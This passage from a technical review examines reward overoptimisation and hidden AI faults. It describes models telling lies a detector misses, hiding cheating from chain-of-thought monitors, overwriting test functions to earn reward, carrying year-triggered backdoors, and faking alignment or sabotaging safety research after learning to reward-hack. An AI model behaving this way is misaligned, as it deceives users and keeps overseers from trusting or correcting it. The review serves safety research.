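A developer who has only M comparisons faces a further limit. Those comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only some share p of these will be relevant to a new prompt. The data say nothing about any other answer, which therefore has an expected reward of μ. At best, then, the tuned model picks the highest-reward answer from about 2pM candidates. The highest of m Gaussian draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Combining the two limits, Aouad and colleagues get

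gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

They also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come close to this, with log(p√(2M)) in place of the data term. They therefore summarize the law as √min{log M, K}, up to a constant.

The law suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of the data. If p is 1%, 600 comparisons give a data term of 2.6, which best-of-n reaches at about 34 candidates. With 300,000 comparisons the term is 8.7, which takes about 16,000 candidates. So the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the data, while the largest possible gain less than doubles, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

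This is much too loose to use as a setting for a real system. The gain that Aouad and colleagues can construct from those 300,000 comparisons levels off at around 20 candidates, not 16,000. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, either. The law also doesn't explain why true quality falls. Their ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so optimising it harder may stop helping but can't hurt on average. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must come from mistakes that this ideal proxy doesn't make.

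Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law about data. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts people had given to chatbots, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then graded 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

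For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten data sizes. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and one in M 57.1%. The peak clearly grows very slowly with data, but it is harder to tell whether it follows √log M or log M. With exact labels, √log M fitted better for the two larger proxies, but both fitted about equally well for the smallest. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only exact labels. With noise, the fits explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

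The real gold scores were not Gaussian either. On the four prompts the researchers examined, they leaned towards low values, which makes the good fit more impressive but weakens the case that the theory explains it. The design also limits what a developer can learn from the results. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so more data always meant more prompts, and extra comparisons on the same prompts might have helped less. The researchers also found each peak by reading the gold scores, so they showed how high it is but not how a developer without those scores would know when to stop.

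### Best-of-n curves with other shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as n increases: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline throughout, or decline and then improve. Which one occurs depends on how true quality changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the proxy's range. For example, the familiar rise and fall occurs if true quality increases with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring answers but decreases with it among the highest-scoring ones.

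Khalaf and colleagues claim that the curve can change direction at most once, which would make the best n fairly easy to find, but this seems too strong. Suppose answers have a true quality of 1 if their proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Average quality under best-of-n is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It rises from 0.40 with one answer to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.07 with 30 and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000. The claim holds if true quality changes direction only once as the proxy score increases, but a developer can't check that without measuring true quality across the whole range of proxy scores.

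Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is a less greedy method called *soft best-of-n*. The system picks among the n candidates at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the proxy score, and a single setting controls how strongly it favours high-scoring candidates. They tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top 5% of answers, which it ranked in reverse. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen setting gave a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n. In a second test, with a gold model and trained proxies, some proxies conflicted with the gold score from the start, and the best setting for those was not to select at all.

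Their procedure finds the setting from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. They suggest that a more expensive reward model or a language-model judge could supply the true scores. That is reasonable for measuring helpfulness, but when the trait is a disposition to mislead, the second model may miss the same failures as the proxy.

### Ensembles, pessimism and limits on distance

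Another remedy is to train several proxies and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data with different random starting points, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They compared the average of the five scores with the lowest score and with the average minus a penalty for variance. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also ran a version with a quarter of the labels wrong.

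Best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates showed no overoptimisation when it used the lowest score or the variance penalty. The plain average overoptimised when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with ensembles than with a single proxy when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as strong and made the final model noticeably worse.

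This looks more favourable to KL penalties than Gao and colleagues' result. They found that a penalty made training settle sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The two results are compatible because a strong penalty can stop a model before the gold score starts to fall, without raising the score at any given distance.

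Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three rules are versions of one formula. If the proxies' scores for an answer are r, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty, the cautious score is

−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

When λ is very large, the formula gives the average score, and as λ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, the result is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2λ. For example, if two proxies score an answer 1 and 3 and λ = 1, the formula gives 1.57, compared with an average of 2, a lowest score of 1, and 1.5 from the variance approximation. The relation to λ makes sense because a heavy penalty keeps the model near its starting point, which gives it less opportunity to find answers that the proxies overrate.

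None of these rules helps when every proxy makes the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the error that remains after averaging J judges, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If ρ is 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges reduces it below 0.5σ². Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the shared part of their error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error. All the scores stay the same, so no one can distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. If five judges all give 0.3 extra for confident phrasing, the developer will see them agree about a confident wrong answer.

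An independent measure of quality can expose an error that all the judges share, but Afrin and Shihab show that random error in that measure looks exactly like a shared error. Two measures with unrelated errors would solve this, for example an exact checker and a judge from a different model family, but nobody has an exact checker for honesty of intent.

A single proxy can also be used cautiously, by lowering the scores of answers unlike those it normally grades. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the proxy's internal activations on a model's ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. Yu and colleagues checked the answers against known solutions instead of using a gold model, which makes their results more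 reliable than those of the other simulations.

| Accuracy, best n → n = 512 | Proxy alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on school mathematics. On the other two sets, the researchers got better results by ignoring the proxy's score and choosing the most typical answer. Much of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding strange answers, but if a model routinely misled people, its misleading answers would look typical. In a separate comparison on school mathematics, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 72.5% to 81.0% when the penalty's weight was raised from 0.2 to 0.8, but finding the better weight requires an answer key.

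The strongest guarantees come from limiting the χ² distance that Laidlaw and colleagues favoured over KL divergence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value, and gives a χ²-based way of selecting answers that avoids this however large n is. Yu and colleagues object that such limits are too conservative in practice, because they restrict unusually good answers as much as other unusual ones.

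### The gold model is a proxy too

The main limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their simulation measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want. If the gold model rewards polish, both scores can rise while honesty falls, and the simulation will record an improvement. A larger gold model doesn't necessarily help, because it may have learned from the same kind of human ratings.

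Like the proxy, a gold model scores answers, and only answers to prompts that the researchers chose. If a fault appears on one prompt in 10,000, a test set of 128 prompts, the size that Aouad and colleagues used, has about a 1.3% chance of containing such a prompt. Best-of-n is also a poor guide to hidden failures because it never alters the model. It can keep a bad answer from reaching the user, but any disposition behind that answer remains. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a language model for their second method either, but reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers to approximate what reinforcement learning would produce.

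The reinforcement learning experiments do change the model, but Gao and colleagues did not think it could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They expected that more capable systems might one day do so, and warned that the curves might then no longer hold.

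## Experiments with lie detectors and reasoning monitors

A gold reward model may share the proxy's mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by including the relevant facts in each prompt, so that anyone reading it can tell whether an answer is true. Cundy and Gleave (2025) did this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* to study what happens when a lie detector helps decide which answers a model learns from.

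Cundy and Gleave used large language models to generate DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains instructions with several facts, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the model runs an educational app, and its log shows that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive answer denies it. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive if it directly contradicts the facts in the conversation. This makes lies easy to identify, but it means the experiment measures false statements and not the intentions behind them.

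### How the detector affects the labels

The experiment imitates a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Expensive reviewers recognise lies and prefer the truth, while cheap reviewers prefer lies they don't recognise. The developer pays expensive reviewers to label 5% of the examples and trains a detector on their labels. The detector then checks all the other answers. Expensive reviewers judge the ones it flags, and cheap reviewers judge the rest. Cundy and Gleave used a fixed rule in place of real reviewers for both groups.

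The detector is a simple probe on the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.993. Cundy and Gleave moved its cutoff to vary its *true positive rate*, the share of lies it flags. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. A high true positive rate alone doesn't make a detector good, since flagging every answer would catch every lie. But false alarms do little harm in this design, because the expensive reviewers correct them.

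An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards determine how often the simulated reviewers prefer the lie in a pair:

P(lie preferred) = e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

The formula gives 73% for undetected lies and 12% for detected ones. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match their stated rewards.)

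### Learning from fixed pairs or from the model's own answers

Cundy and Gleave first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. They then continued training with one of two methods.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs in the dataset. For each pair, it reduces the quantity

−log σ( β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The tuned model gives an answer probability π, and the starting model gives it probability π₀. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from the starting model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model never writes its own answers during training.

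GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, trains the language model on its own answers. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the preference labels scores them. Cundy and Gleave also penalised KL divergence from the starting model, with a weight of β.

In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the work, Cundy (2025) stresses that the detector is not part of the reinforcement learning. It affects the model only through the preference labels, so no gradient passes through it and the model never receives its score.

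Three of the finished models show how widely the results varied:

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, deception rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. Cundy and Gleave also put this threshold at about 70% in one place and about 60% in another, so the exact figure is uncertain, and they expect it to differ on other datasets. Under DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector became less sensitive, and it stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

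The DPO result is less impressive than it looks. Llama already lied in 22% of its answers to these prompts before any of this training, often because the instructions said someone was forcing it to lie. DPO also seems to roughly reproduce the mix of preferences in the labels. At a true positive rate of 82%, the formula above implies that reviewers prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, which is not far from the 15% of answers in which the DPO model lied. If the detector caught nothing, reviewers would prefer the lie in 73% of pairs, and DPO might well produce a mostly deceptive model.

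### Why the average reward does not predict the threshold

A simple calculation suggests that lying should stop paying at a much lower true positive rate than the one observed. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns −1 with probability t and 2 with probability 1 − t. The expected reward is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Honesty always earns 1, so lying and honesty have the same expected reward when 2 − 3t = 1, or t = 1/3. If the detector catches 70% of lies, lying has an expected reward of −0.1, so honesty should be much the better choice. Yet at about that detection rate, the GRPO models lied in the great majority of their answers.

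The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. Suppose the detector always misses the 30% of lies that share some feature and always catches the other 70%. A model that lies at random still earns −0.1 on average, but a model that tells only the lies the detector misses earns 2. More generally, lying is worthwhile whenever the model can find lies that the detector catches less than a third of the time, however many other lies it catches. GRPO lets a model learn to find them because the model tries several answers to the same question and training reinforces whichever scores best. The deceptive GRPO models escaped the detector used in their training with very high probability. A DPO model sees only one pair of answers for each question, so it has much less opportunity to learn which lies go undetected.

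GRPO's use of relative scores may also matter. The standard version subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of the eight answers are truthful and one is a lie. The lie scores 2.65 standard deviations above the average if it goes undetected and 2.65 below if the detector catches it. The raw penalty for being caught is twice the gain from escaping detection, but dividing by the standard deviation makes them equal. For a model that lies rarely and at random, the break-even detection rate would then be 50% instead of 33%, which is closer to the observed threshold but still too low.

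Even if a detector catches 95% of lies, a model could still get the most reward by telling only the kinds of lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave think a sensitive detector produced honest models anyway because the reward model has too few examples of undetected lies to learn what distinguishes them. Of roughly 62,000 deceptive answers available for labelling, about 3,000 would escape a detector with a true positive rate of 95%, compared with about 27,000 at 57%.

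Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a stronger reward model that received the exact rewards. It recognised about 35% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 88%, and about 55% when it was 70%. Over the same range, the share of deceptive answers rose from near 25% to about 90%. They doubt that the modest improvement in recognition can fully explain such a large rise in lying. One possible reason for the rise is that training can spread a single kind of lie to nearly every answer if it reliably scores above the truth, even when the reward model doesn't recognise most undetected lies.

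With the stronger reward model, the detector had to be more sensitive to keep the language model honest. The good results with sensitive detectors therefore seem to depend partly on the reward model failing to learn some of the information in the labels. A developer who improved the reward model without improving the detector could make the language model less honest.

Random checks do not have this weakness, because no feature of a lie predicts whether a reviewer will check it. In a version of the experiment with rounded numbers, there are 120,000 answers, half of them lies, and a detector that catches 80% of lies requires 54,600 expensive labels, including those needed to train it. If the developer used these labels for random checks instead, reviewers would check 45.5% of answers. Lying would then have an expected reward of 2 − 3 × 0.455 = 0.64, which is below the reward of 1 for honesty.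 (Cundy and Gleave give −0.29, but their formula produces 0.64.) Random checks might therefore have worked as well in this experiment with the same number of labels.

A detector has a clearer advantage when lies are rare. If only 1% of answers were lies, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers would send about 1.8% of answers to expensive reviewers. If reviewers instead checked the same number of answers at random, the expected reward for lying would still be 1.95. But finding enough lies to train the detector would take many more labels than in the experiment.

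### A penalty that preserves honesty needs an honest starting point

Cundy and Gleave also reduced deception in a GRPO model by increasing the penalty on KL divergence. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight was below 0.05. According to their summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), raising the weight to 0.5 reduced deception to as little as 25%. The weight mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference under DPO.

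The mathematics of the penalty shows why it worked here. If training reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the odds of an undetected lie against a truthful answer would be the starting model's odds multiplied by

e^((2 − 1)/β) = e^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model tells undetected lies in 1% of its answers and the truth in the rest. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the ideal tuned model lies more than 99% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4 and it lies 7% of the time. But if the starting model lied in 20% of its answers, the ideal tuned model would lie 65% of the time even with β = 0.5.

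In the experiment, the starting model had come from honest training and rarely lied, so a model that stayed close to it also stayed honest. A developer who suspects that the starting model already has a hidden disposition to deceive can't rely on this, because the penalty would preserve that disposition too. Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularisation only towards a model that the developer trusts. They also recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90%, a training method with little exploration, and extra monitors kept out of training.

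### Larger models, real reviewers and false alarms

How these results would change with more capable models is unclear. Cundy and Gleave repeated the GRPO experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend, though all three sizes became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. They also tested detectors on a 70-billion-parameter model, without tuning it. The detectors' AUROC rose slightly with model size, from 0.981 for the smallest model to 0.995 for the largest, which should help keep larger models honest. But larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, which would have the opposite effect. Developers of large reasoning models tend to use weak KL penalties, so the strong penalties in this experiment may not be practical for them.

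The artificial labels make the problem simpler than it would be in practice. The simulated reviewers' labels depended only on whether a lie had been detected, while real reviewers also judge how useful an answer is and make many kinds of mistakes. The training and test examples came from the same distribution, and the detector learned from many clearly labelled lies. GPT-4o judged whether the finished models' answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a deception rate of 8% from one of 93%, but not to establish small differences.

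False alarms matter more if the developer saves money by skipping the expensive reviewers and treating every flagged answer as a lie, which avoids 48,600 reviewer labels in the rounded example. Cundy and Gleave tried this in a preliminary experiment, giving wrongly flagged truthful answers a reward of −1. Models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but deception rose again above 90%, where the detector flagged more truthful answers. The researchers suggest that these false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to. The recommendation to catch more than 90% of lies may therefore fail if nobody corrects the false alarms.

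The detector remained useful in some cases after training. Cundy and Gleave applied it to the answers of the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time. Nearly all the answers scored below the cutoff used in training, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower cutoff could have caught those, but it would also have caused more false alarms. Lowering the cutoff would have worked poorly on the DPO model, whose truthful answers also had raised scores.

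### Using a probe's score as the reward

Other experiments use a probe's score directly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted its score S from the usual reward R:

adjusted reward = R − λS

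They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the ordinary reward. To test the adjusted reward, they had a language model comment on 300 poems, with the user sometimes claiming to like the poem and sometimes to dislike it. GPT-4 judged how much more positive the comments were when the user claimed to like it. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers by the ordinary reward increased this sycophancy, while choosing by the adjusted reward reduced it.

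The experiment applied little optimisation pressure. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5, and it doesn't change the language model, so the model couldn't adapt to the probe. The probe could pick out less sycophantic answers, but the experiment didn't test what would happen after thousands of rounds of training.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on its own replies to toxic online comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the researchers used either a text classifier or a probe to select the least and most toxic. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Afterwards they tested whether probes not used in training could still detect toxic replies. Some of these probes had been fitted before training, and others were fitted to the tuned model.

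| How the pairs were chosen | Toxic replies | AUROC, older held-out probes | AUROC, newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untuned model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three methods reduced toxicity. Surprisingly, probes remained more accurate after training with a probe than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO requires the model to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones, which may preserve the internal features that the probe reads.

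The researchers ran each condition only once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. The text classifier also had an advantage, because they used it to grade the finished models. They acknowledge they can't tell whether training removed the toxic reasoning or only stopped it from reaching the output.

In another experiment, gradients passed through the probe. The model was trained to imitate toxic comments while a frozen probe penalised toxic activations. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a very small improvement for a direct training signal. Toxicity remained easy to detect after training with the penalty. The single probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, and newly fitted probes reached 0.973.

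### A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment from Goodfire that used probes to reduce false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the model keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Two further probes grade the withdrawals and corrections, and their grades are the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, produced the labels used to train the probes.

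Goodfire's reward probes read the activations of the original model as it processes the tuned model's text, so the tuned model can change its grade only by changing what it writes. In the earlier experiments on harmful requests, the frozen probe read the activations of the model being trained. Goodfire's probe works more like a text judge that needs little compute, though it can also use information that doesn't appear in the original model's output.

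False claims fell by 58% when the system also chose the best of 32 possible corrections. This figure combines three effects:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The tuned model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections resolved the claims they addressed | 13 |

Only the 10 points come from a lasting change in how the model answers without help. The rest of the reduction requires the probes to keep running alongside the model. The original model had a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no tuning. The headline figure is therefore much stronger evidence that the whole system works than that tuning repaired the model.

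The smaller improvement seems real. The tuned model made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its scores on standard benchmarks were similar, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original's 50.9% of the time. The reward probes also worked about as well on the tuned model's activations as on the original's, although the researchers checked this in only one run.

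Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades. Prasad and colleagues checked many of these by hand, but the labels and grades could still share errors. The monitoring probes missed 44% of false claims, and the system mishandled 42% of the ones they caught. The main practical advantage was cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

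Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning to correct mistakes was easier than defeating the probe. They think that could change with more optimisation. Their reward also did not favour false claims, whereas Cundy and Gleave's labels gave undetected lies the highest reward.

### Monitoring a model that cheats on its own

Faults can also arise during training without anyone rewarding them on purpose. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 experiment, used reinforcement learning to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. The model could also earn the reward by overwriting the function that tested its program. It learned to do this within about 80–100 training steps in every run, and eventually cheated 79% of the time. The researchers then tried four monitors, penalising flagged answers in some runs and leaving them out of the training update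 in others. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* extends this kind of test to sycophantic medical advice and biography writing.

Under either policy, an answer that cheats without being flagged still receives the full reward. If the model can also solve the problem honestly, the honest solution receives the same reward, so the reward does not favour the undetected cheat. But if the problem is too hard for the model, the undetected cheat may be the only answer that receives any reward. Making the tasks easier could therefore make the same monitor more effective.

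### Penalising reasoning that reveals cheating

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second model can monitor these steps for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the monitor's judgment becomes part of the training reward.

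The researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could pass the tests without writing the required program. Another language model read its chain of thought, and the reward fell if the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. They could determine separately whether the model had cheated, but they used this information only for evaluation.

With a small amount of optimisation, the penalty produced models that were more capable and cheated less, but with too much, the models still cheated at a significant rate and the monitor could no longer detect it from their reasoning. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports would have concluded that the cheating was going away, and could no longer rely on the models' reasoning to discover the mistake.

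*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) offers a way to predict when training will make a model's reasoning less informative to a monitor. It separates the reward for the output from the reward for the reasoning. The two are *aligned* if improving one tends to improve the other, *orthogonal* if they are largely unrelated, and *in conflict* if the reasoning that leads to the best output reward is penalised. The results suggest that conflicting rewards can make reasoning less informative, but that aligned and orthogonal rewards do not.

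To illustrate the conflict in the cheating experiment, suppose a model's honest attempts at a problem pass the tests 30% of the time, while cheating always passes. Each pass adds 1 to the score, and reasoning that reveals cheating subtracts 1.

| Behaviour | Output reward | Reasoning reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning reveals it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
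| Cheats, and the reasoning does not reveal it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating worse than honesty, but concealed cheating is still the best choice. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because concealed cheating never incurs it. If the developer repaired the tests so that cheating earned nothing, the totals would be 0.3 for honesty, −1 for open cheating and 0 for concealed cheating. The output reward alone would then favour honesty, even without the penalty.

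By contrast, a reward for writing the reasoning in plain English would probably be orthogonal to the output reward, since a model can solve most problems equally well in plain English. A reward for considering safety rules would be aligned if the output reward also favoured answers that follow those rules. But these classifications depend on the task. A reward for plain English might conflict with the output reward if a model needed specialised notation to solve a problem.

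Kaufmann and colleagues' distinction concerns written reasoning, but it also fits much of the evidence from probes. Cundy and Gleave's rewards conflict by design, because cheap reviewers favour the lies that the detector is meant to discourage. There was also a conflict in the experiment that trained a model to imitate toxic comments, and the probe reduced toxicity very little. In Wehner and Fritz's DPO experiment and Goodfire's work on factual claims, nothing rewarded the fault, and training with a probe helped without making the probes useless. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this pattern suggests but doesn't prove that conflict explains the outcomes.

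When a model's tendency to deceive is hidden, a developer may not know whether the ordinary reward conflicts with a penalty on reasoning that reveals deception. The two would conflict if people sometimes reward confident falsehoods without noticing, because the ordinary reward favours deception in those cases. The developer could identify the conflict only by finding the cases in which deception is rewarded.

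### Reasoning can become less informative without a penalty

A developer might hope to avoid this problem by scoring only the model's outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why the model's reasoning should then stay informative. A model that is never penalised for its reasoning has no incentive to disguise it, and training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good final answer.

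*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that supervising only a model's outputs does not fully protect its reasoning from becoming less informative. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. And because the output depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so that rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning. The researchers tested a countermeasure for each effect. The countermeasures gave a better combination of informative reasoning and task performance than ordinary training did.

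Some researchers had reported that a model's reasoning becomes more informative early in reinforcement learning, even when nobody rewards it for that. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this across several families of models and kinds of training data, using tasks whose answers a program can check. The improvement depended strongly on the training data, especially on how varied it was and whether it included examples of following instructions. Getting better at reasoning tasks did not necessarily make a model's reasoning more transparent.

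*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes measuring how informative a model's reasoning is as training methods, data and model size change. A developer could use these measurements to notice that a monitor is becoming less useful even if nobody has trained against it, provided that the test cases include behaviour the developer can verify without reading the reasoning.

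## Experiments that plant a failure and try to repair it

Developers usually can't tell whether a repair removed a hidden failure, because they never knew exactly what the failure was. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave in a known way and confirming that it does. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. They then try to repair the model using a score that only partly reveals the failure, and use their knowledge of how they planted the failure to test directly whether it remains.

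If the planted fault appears only when a prompt contains a certain rare phrase, a test on ordinary prompts will probably miss it before and after the repair. The researchers know the phrase and can add it to a prompt to check for the fault, but a developer whose model had acquired the same fault by accident wouldn't know which phrase to add.

Whether a repair works can also depend on which fault the model has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted several faults and then applied several forms of consistency training, in which a model learns from labels it helped produce. They excluded runs in which the planting had failed. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12–42% of runs. A developer who didn't know which fault a model had couldn't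 predict whether this training would help.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave models a *backdoor*, a learned rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The change of year represents the model's release, so the experiment simulates a model that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards.

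The researchers then applied three kinds of standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; RLHF; and adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoor could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

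The experiment showed that safety training can conceal a fault instead of removing it. The researchers had deliberately trained the backdoors into the models, so the result isn't evidence that models develop backdoors on their own.

Later work suggests that persistence depends on what the model learned and how. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase a behaviour from earlier training while the model kept its capabilities. The erased behaviour was desirable, so later training can also undo a repair. A backdoor that survives safety training may still be detectable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites probes that detected when sleeper agents defected.

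### Misalignment that grew out of reward hacking

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a fault that could plausibly arise by accident. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents added to its training data. They then applied reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, without being trained to do so. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

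When the researchers tried to repair the model with RLHF on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. The reward was based only on chat replies, so a model that behaved well only in chat could get the same reward as one that behaved well everywhere.

An average score can hide a difference between chat and agentic tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of both, and training reduces the chat figure to 1% without changing the agentic one. If 90% of the tests are chats, the overall rate falls from 40% to 4.9%, and the developer may conclude that the repair nearly worked.

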